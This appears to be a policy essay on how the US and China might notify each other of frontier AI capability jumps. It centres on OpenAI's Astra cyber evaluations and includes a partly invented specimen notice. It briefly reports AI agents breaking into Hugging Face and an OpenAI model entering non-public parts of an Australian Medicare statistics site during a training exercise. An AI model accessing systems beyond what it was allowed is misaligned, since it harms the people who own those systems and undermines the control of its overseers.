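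On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, and the tests were only a few days old. OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, had begun to monitor all use of Astra as an agent, and planned to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

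Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of post-training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then set it to work on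 a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways to take control of both.

OpenAI planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not say when it would release the general version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the release came two days after that report, 27 days after the first announcement.

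An evaluation trigger would have worked well here, since the test results came nearly four weeks before the release. A compute threshold might have produced a notice months earlier, but that notice could not have mentioned hacking. A trigger based only on access by outside testers or customers could have produced a notice too late for a rival to prepare.

Like the August statement, any notice should say whether the new system was involved in recent incidents that a rival might link to it. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, VOA reported. OpenAI stated that Astra was not involved. Otherwise, a foreign intelligence service might have linked Astra to the break-in and concluded that OpenAI had already tried its new weapon on a real target.

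However, the statement didn't specify which of the two conditions Astra might meet. This matters to a rival because a tool that finds flaws for engineers is less alarming than one that conducts whole attacks. The statement also gave no date for the next update, so a rival that heard nothing for ten days couldn't have known whether OpenAI was still testing or had found something worse.

### A specimen notice

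The US government might have sent Beijing a notice like this on 7 August:

> **Possible increase in the hacking ability of an American AI model**
>
> 1. **Development.** Recent tests suggest that Astra, a model that OpenAI is developing, may be able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human help. Astra took no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face.
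>
> 2. **Purpose.** OpenAI intends to sell Astra as a general-purpose product. We are sending this notice so that you do not mistake the test results for preparations for an attack. We ask nothing of you in return.
>
> 3. **Confidence.** OpenAI has not confirmed this ability. We estimate a 40% to 70% chance that further tests will confirm it.
>
> 4. **Safeguards.** OpenAI has paused internal work on Astra that does not meet its stricter security rules. It monitors Astra whenever the model acts as an agent, and interrupts high-risk activity.
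>
> 5. **Access.** The public cannot use Astra. OpenAI's staff are working with it under these rules, and US government agencies and selected safety organisations will test it. We will notify you before anyone else receives access.
>
> 6. **Next update.** We will write again on 21 August even if nothing has changed, and within 24 hours if any statement above stops being true.

The facts about the tests and safeguards come from OpenAI's announcement. The probability, the promise about access, the update schedule and the wording of the purpose are invented.

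The fifth paragraph would probably worry Beijing most. American agencies were going to test a model that might break into protected systems, and an agency that tests a hacking tool could also decide to use it. The notice could add that the agencies would only test the model, but Beijing would have no way to check this. Washington should not include that promise unless it was also true of the intelligence agencies. Otherwise, it would be better to say only who had access than to claim a purely civilian purpose.

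Proposals for the US–China incident channel contain fewer statements about intentions. *Incident reporting*, for instance, recommends a short summary within 48 hours that covers the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, its effects and the follow-up. No failure had occurred on 7 August, so the notice had to rely more on its stated purpose and confidence level.

### How should a sender express doubt?

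OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" was honest, but it fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 80%. An official who expects the worst will assume the higher figure, and a translator may choose a stronger or weaker phrase without noticing. A range of 40% to 70% is harder to misread or mistranslate, and it lets the recipient check the sender's estimates against later results. If a sender uses that range in ten notices, further tests should confirm about five or six of the abilities. If they confirm nine, the sender has probably been playing down its results.

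A sender should also separate what testers saw from what they infer. "The model exploited 12 of 20 flaws" is an observation, while "the model could break into a bank" is a guess about targets nobody tested. The notice should add that a poor score may reflect poor elicitation. It should leave out company labels, because an official who has never read OpenAI's rules may take "Critical" to mean an emergency is under way.

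A reassuring statement in a notice needs the quickest correction if it stops being true. On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August and announced this on 1 September. The four-day delay hardly mattered to ordinary readers, but a rival that had relaxed because of the pause, and then learned from a spy that the run had resumed, might have concluded that the pause was a lie from the start. A notice that mentions a pause should therefore include a promise to tell the rival before work resumes.

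Changes in confidence are less urgent. The sender could write early only when its new estimate falls outside the old range, and otherwise wait for the scheduled update. Under that rule, the preliminary evidence of 18 August would not have required a correction, but the finding of 1 September would have.

A sender should correct an earlier notice whether the system turns out to be more or less capable than reported, but a rival will need better evidence for a downgrade than for an upgrade. If Washington had reported that Astra lacked the ability after all, Beijing would have had little reason to believe it, because Washington could have said so whether or not it was true. Beijing would have needed something more, such as an outside tester's account of what changed.

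### When too many notices arrive

The five triggers in the first table would produce about 250 notices a year from one country. O'Brien and colleagues planned for a similar scale. They estimate that their American coordinator would need 15 staff and an annual budget of about $8 million to handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year. A thousand reports a year would mean four every working day, and a foreign government would have to read each one in translation and wonder why it was sent.

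Suppose that five of the 250 notices matter and that analysts have time to study 50 closely. If they can't tell which are important, they will on average study only one of the five. A deceptive sender could exploit this by sending every notice the rules allow and placing the important one among them, so that nobody could accuse it of failing to disclose.

Vague triggers make the problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if the law doesn't define dangerous capabilities clearly, companies may report too much to avoid blame for omissions. The alert thresholds for the US–China incident channel were also still unclear in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

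One possible remedy is modeled on the European calendar of military exercises. Each side could report large training runs, wide internal deployments and ordinary changes of access in one list every three months. It would send a separate notice only for an evaluation result near a danger level, a jump that a fresh test has confirmed, or new access for an army or intelligence agency. On the earlier assumptions, that would leave perhaps 20 separate notices a year, few enough for senior analysts to read them all.

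Cutting much further would lose the benefits of routine. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep such a channel working, and the quarterly lists would serve that purpose. Each list should begin with whatever differs most from the previous one, so that readers don't mistake an unusually large run for a routine entry, as officials in Moscow may have done with the notice of the Norwegian rocket launch.

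## Would companies or governments send such notices, and through what channel?

Washington would have needed OpenAI's test results, the political will to share them, and an office in Beijing that was expecting such messages to send the specimen notice about Astra. In August 2026, no federal law required OpenAI to give the government the results, and the two governments had no dedicated channel for messages about AI. In September 2026, they agreed to create one, but only for incidents.

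### From the laboratory to the rival's analysts

Suppose an American AI company gets a startling test result. Its testers would first have to convince managers and lawyers that the result is sound and that outsiders should hear about it. The company would then probably tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that has agreements with the major American AI companies to evaluate their models before release. CAISI can judge the result but doesn't conduct diplomacy, so it would pass a draft notice to the State Department. The White House and the intelligence agencies would want to approve the text.

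In Beijing, the foreign ministry would receive the notice, but it lacks technical expertise, as logogram points out. The ministry would forward the notice to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. The CAC would still have to brief the analysts who study American data centres, and they would have to brief the leaders who would decide on sabotage or attack.

That makes six handovers between the testers and the analysts. If, to use invented figures, each handover works nine times out of ten and takes two working days, only about 53% of notices arrive, and they take 12 working days. A notice sent on 7 August, the day of OpenAI's first statement about Astra, would have reached the Chinese analysts on 25 August. By then they could have read both that statement and OpenAI's public update of 18 August. Although the real success rate and delay may differ, a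 private notice about a test result will rarely arrive before a press release. It is worth sending mainly if it contains something the company cannot credibly say in public, such as which government agencies have access to the model.

A notice about a training run has more time to travel, because the company plans the run months ahead.

A Chinese notice would follow the same route in reverse and face similar obstacles. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who understand advanced AI work mostly in companies and universities, while the government has the authority to manage a national crisis. An official who doesn't understand a test result will probably be slow to send it to a foreign power.

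### OpenAI and the Australian health portal

The best recent evidence on how quickly companies send notices concerns an incident rather than a capability. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The company reportedly learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

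Between 72 and 101 days therefore passed before Australia heard from OpenAI, depending on the exact day in June. OpenAI already knew for at least ten of those days, and perhaps as many as forty. Even ten days is far longer than the 48 hours that one proposal for the US–China channel would allow. This was also an easy case, because the information only had to pass once, from a company to the government of an American ally.

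We can learn little about capability notices from the delay before August, because a company can't overlook its own training run the way it can overlook what one of its agents did on a distant website. The delay after August is more worrying, because by then OpenAI only had to decide what to say and to whom. It was much quicker with Astra, publishing its doubts within a day of forming them. It probably helped that OpenAI's safety framework had already defined the danger level. It may also have helped that the Astra news advertised a powerful product, while the Medicare news was simply embarrassing.

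If the portal had been Chinese, the Chinese government might have found the intruder on its own in July. It would then have had several weeks to decide whether the United States had attacked it, and neither OpenAI nor the US government could have explained the intrusion, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it.

### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that notifies Beijing has to assume that Chinese competitors will read the notice, since the Chinese government wants them to catch up. It might accept this if the notice made sabotage less likely. But only the sender gives information to its competitors, while every company whose data centres China might attack benefits. Each company would prefer that another send the reassuring notice, so companies are likely to send too few voluntarily, even if all of them would gain from the notices.

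Lawyers would raise other objections. If a notice warned that a model might be able to break into banks, and criminals later used the model to do so, the victims could cite the notice as proof that the company had known of the danger. Antitrust law is a smaller problem for a notice to a government than for messages between competitors, who could appear to be coordinating their release dates. A company that wrote to Beijing directly would also have to consider the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids unauthorised private citizens to deal with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. No court has ever convicted anyone under the act, but few companies would want to risk prosecution.

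Export controls give a company a reason to be careful about what it tells even its own government. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings Institution, 2026). The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but not on the more capable Mythos 5. After this, a laboratory may hesitate to tell officials that its next model is dangerous, because they could stop it from selling the model abroad.

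US export rules can also cover technical information, but they generally exempt whatever a company has published, so a public announcement may be legally safer than a private letter to Beijing with the same contents.

Chinese companies that release their models openly may have more to hide about their chips than about the finished models. The Institute for Progress estimated that rented data centres abroad had been on course to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* in The Straits Times. An honest notice about a large Chinese training run might therefore give Washington evidence for its next round of restrictions. Even a rounded figure for computation could raise the question of where the chips came from.

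### What companies already tell each other

American companies already have a channel in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from outsiders, and capabilities of concern. A company that discovered its model could help design a weapon might tell the other members through the Forum before it told the public.

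This comes close to a capability notice, but the recipients are commercial competitors in the same country, who pose no military threat to each other. They face the same attackers and regulators, so they have good reasons to exchange warnings. The agreement also leaves out ordinary commercial training runs, which may be what a foreign government most needs to hear about.

No Chinese company belongs to the Forum, and Chinese and American laboratories seem to have no equivalent link. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies signed safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance, but the commitments do not oblige them to tell foreigners anything. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their software. That group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think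 tank's request for access.

Scientists from both countries meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety and other unofficial talks. They can explain how a test works, but they have little freedom to reveal an employer's unpublished results. Xiao writes that the scientists' opportunities to meet have become increasingly limited, and wants meetings in third countries where researchers need not worry about their future travel.

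Xiao also cites, as a sign that cooperation matters, the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the defenders contained with the help of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This seems to be weaker evidence than Xiao suggests, because anyone can download the model, so the defenders could use it without contacting Z.ai or the Chinese government.

### What Washington fears

President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China, VOA reports. Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If the American government is comfortable talking because it is ahead, it will be reluctant to send a notice that helps China catch up, and perhaps even more reluctant to send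 one that shows China has caught up.

Theft makes such notices harder. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

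A short notice would probably help a distiller very little. A distiller needs the model's answers, which it can't get until someone outside the developer has access, and once the model is on sale, the distiller can learn about it from the advertising. A notice would be more useful to someone who wants to steal the weights, because it could show which unreleased model was worth stealing. The State Department could reduce this risk by leaving out the model's name and location, but a member of Congress could still ask why the administration was sending news of American models to a government it had just accused of stealing them.

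Officials also worry about appearing to answer to a foreign power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the new dialogue with China in September but warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A notice binds nobody, so it falls short of global governance, but regularly sending Beijing a list of American training runs might still look like a step toward it to the public.

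The best reason for Washington to send notices is that it would like to receive them from Beijing, which is unlikely to send any if it gets none. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in 2025, and some American strategists have since discussed striking Chinese data centres after a surprise breakthrough. An American president who had already received twenty accurate notices from Beijing could compare them with any alarming reports of such a breakthrough.

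### What Beijing fears

Chinese officials talk more about reciprocity. In September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other and that each side's concerns receive equal treatment, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state media supplement in the Los Angeles Times. He was speaking about the whole relationship, not AI.

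Equal treatment is hard to define for notices. Suppose American companies start 30 training runs a year above some threshold and Chinese companies start six. If both sides use the same threshold, Washington sends five times as many notices as Beijing and may complain that it is disclosing more. If they instead agree to send six each, Washington can choose which 24 runs to leave out. Beijing could also object to the common threshold, since its six notices might cover nearly all of China's leading models, while American notices could still omit secret military work.

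Deciding who defines a threat is harder. In September the United States proposed a system for incidents serious enough to count as national security events, but each government already sees such threats in the other country's products. According to Xiao, a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. If Beijing reported the alleged backdoor through the channel, Washington would probably take this as an accusation.

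Xiao concedes that Beijing has not published its own agenda, which has left the Americans to propose many of the topics. Bessent's remarks in May can only have increased Chinese doubts, because he spoke of setting rules that reflected American best practices and values and then rolling them out to the world. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators also suspected that Washington wanted the talks because it was afraid of losing the race.

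China still has a strong reason to send notices because, as the country catching up, it may have the most to fear from being misread. It also has the strongest reason to hide a real breakthrough, so American analysts would have to give less weight to reassuring Chinese notices.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for a discussion that drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers the deeper explanation that Beijing treated the talks as a pillar of a more stable relationship, like earlier talks on climate,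 while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. If Beijing still sees the talks that way, it may suspend them during a dispute, as it has done with military contacts.

No further official talks took place for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May. Bessent described the dialogue's purpose as keeping powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, a goal both governments can agree on without telling each other anything about their own models.

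The American proposal of 20 September went further. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan, and Bessent suggested that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. That phrase could easily cover training runs, although the proposal did not. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. China's official account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the proposal.

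Five days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel, and both governments confirmed the channel on 26 September, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China calls the dialogue simply an AI dialogue. The different names could matter if a fairly ordinary system causes an accident and one side replies that it was not superintelligence.

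Of all official statements, one in Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November comes closest to the purpose of notification. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the measures he listed were an exchange of testing methods, human control over the technology, and alerts about serious incidents. None of these involves explaining ambiguous developments to the other country, such as telling Beijing that a half-finished data centre in Texas will be used to train a chatbot.

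On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later and reached an understanding on military decisions, which Bessent described afterwards. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent, the day after the meeting, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, complaining that the chip rules violated the leaders' understandings.

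*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, said only that the round was due that month. News coverage since then does not seem to have confirmed that it took place or reported an outcome. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

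### What the two governments have not settled

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. When the agreement came out, it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

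It is also unclear who would staff the channel. Triolo told VOA that it would probably need its own technical staff, in existing AI safety institutions or new agencies. For now, Bessent and He run the dialogue, and UDN reported that officials were preparing the November round as part of their trade talks. Senior economic officials meet often and have the authority to make the channel work, but they would be handling AI safety while bargaining over tariffs and minerals. A dispute about chips could therefore end the incident channel, even though Greer kept chips off the agenda.

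Bessent has promised swift notification without giving a number of hours, and the governments have not said how soon the receiver must reply, which can matter as much as the speed of the warning. According to logogram, a call on the telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. That is far too slow if an AI agent is already inside a power network. A three-month training run would leave plenty of time for a reply, so regular contact would be more useful than a hotline.

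The companies also have no public role. Manoj Harjani of RSIS in Singapore told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. Washington had apparently considered involving them, since Nikkei reported before the September talks that the Americans would ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats.

### Could the channel carry capability notices?

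Researchers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. Most of the proposals deal with incidents and risks, so applying them to news of training runs and test results takes some interpretation.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a permanent dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, which would include people from industry. Their involvement would help with notification, because companies know about training runs before diplomats do. The routine exchanges would also be a good place to share a quarterly list of large runs, if the two sides agreed to discuss capabilities as well as risks.

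Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. It shows that regular meetings on a narrow subject can last for decades, but also that a political dispute can interrupt them. Beijing broke off these meetings, along with other contacts, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Elmgren also worked with Clarissa Koh on the provisional recommendations in logogram, which describe a smaller channel. In their plan, the State Department would run the American end with help from CAISI, and the foreign ministry would run the Chinese end with help from the CAC. The State Department already houses the centre that exchanges missile launch notices with Russia, so it has experience with this kind of routine work. Technical staff could talk to each other before a message went up the political hierarchy, which would reduce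 the delay in the relay.

But the proposal counts an event as an incident only if an AI system has endangered life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. That would exclude nearly everything a capability notice would cover, such as a commercial training run or a high score in a sealed test. The channel is also meant to give neither side an advantage, and a notice about a stronger model arguably gives one. The proposal would allow the channel's scope to grow later, so the two governments could add capability notices, but only by relaxing some of the rules that make incident notices acceptable.

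MacCarthy and Schonander would rather begin with regular meetings where technical experts describe how they test models and reduce risks. They reject negotiation, and neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. This suits voluntary notification, since a sender could report a training run without demanding a report in return. They also suggest that the two sides might promise to contact each other between meetings when "an extraordinary or urgent development takes place". Read literally, this would cover a startling test result even if nothing had gone wrong, but not a routine training run, which the experts could discuss at their regular meetings.

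Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes that the agencies concerned name emergency contact points first and build more formal arrangements later. The proposed subjects include major accidents, cyber events and "unexpected frontier model behavior". A model that broke into most of its testers' mock networks might qualify, particularly if its developer had predicted a low score. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that contact points and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, and that the two sides need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not trust each other. This may be too optimistic for capability notices, because although both countries are vulnerable to a runaway agent, when one of them builds a much stronger model, the other may feel that it alone is vulnerable.

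| Design | What would prompt a message | Could it carry test results? | Could it carry training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren | Incidents, plus routine exchanges | Yes, if the shared definitions include them | Yes, in the routine exchanges |
| logogram | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent response | Only after a change of definition | Only as a separate type of message |
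| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular meetings, plus urgent developments | Yes, if they are startling enough | At the regular meetings |
| Xiao | Accidents and unexpected model behaviour | Probably, if they surprise the developer | Not without a wider remit |

Test results look easier to add than training runs. A result that shows a danger to both countries, such as a finding that a model can help terrorists design a pathogen, is close to what the governments have already agreed to discuss. A notice about a training run would disclose something about the sender's strength without a shared danger to justify it.

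Adding either could also damage the channel. If Washington reports a powerful new model, Beijing might take the notice for a threat and stop answering. If incident warnings use the same line and staff, Beijing may then miss the next one about a runaway agent. The governments could reduce this risk by having one office handle both types of message under separate agreements, so that a dispute over capability notices would not automatically suspend incident warnings. They could also start with routine information, such as a quarterly list of training runs that the companies have already announced. Neither side would learn much from the first few lists, but officials would find out how long a message takes to get from San Francisco to the right official in Beijing.
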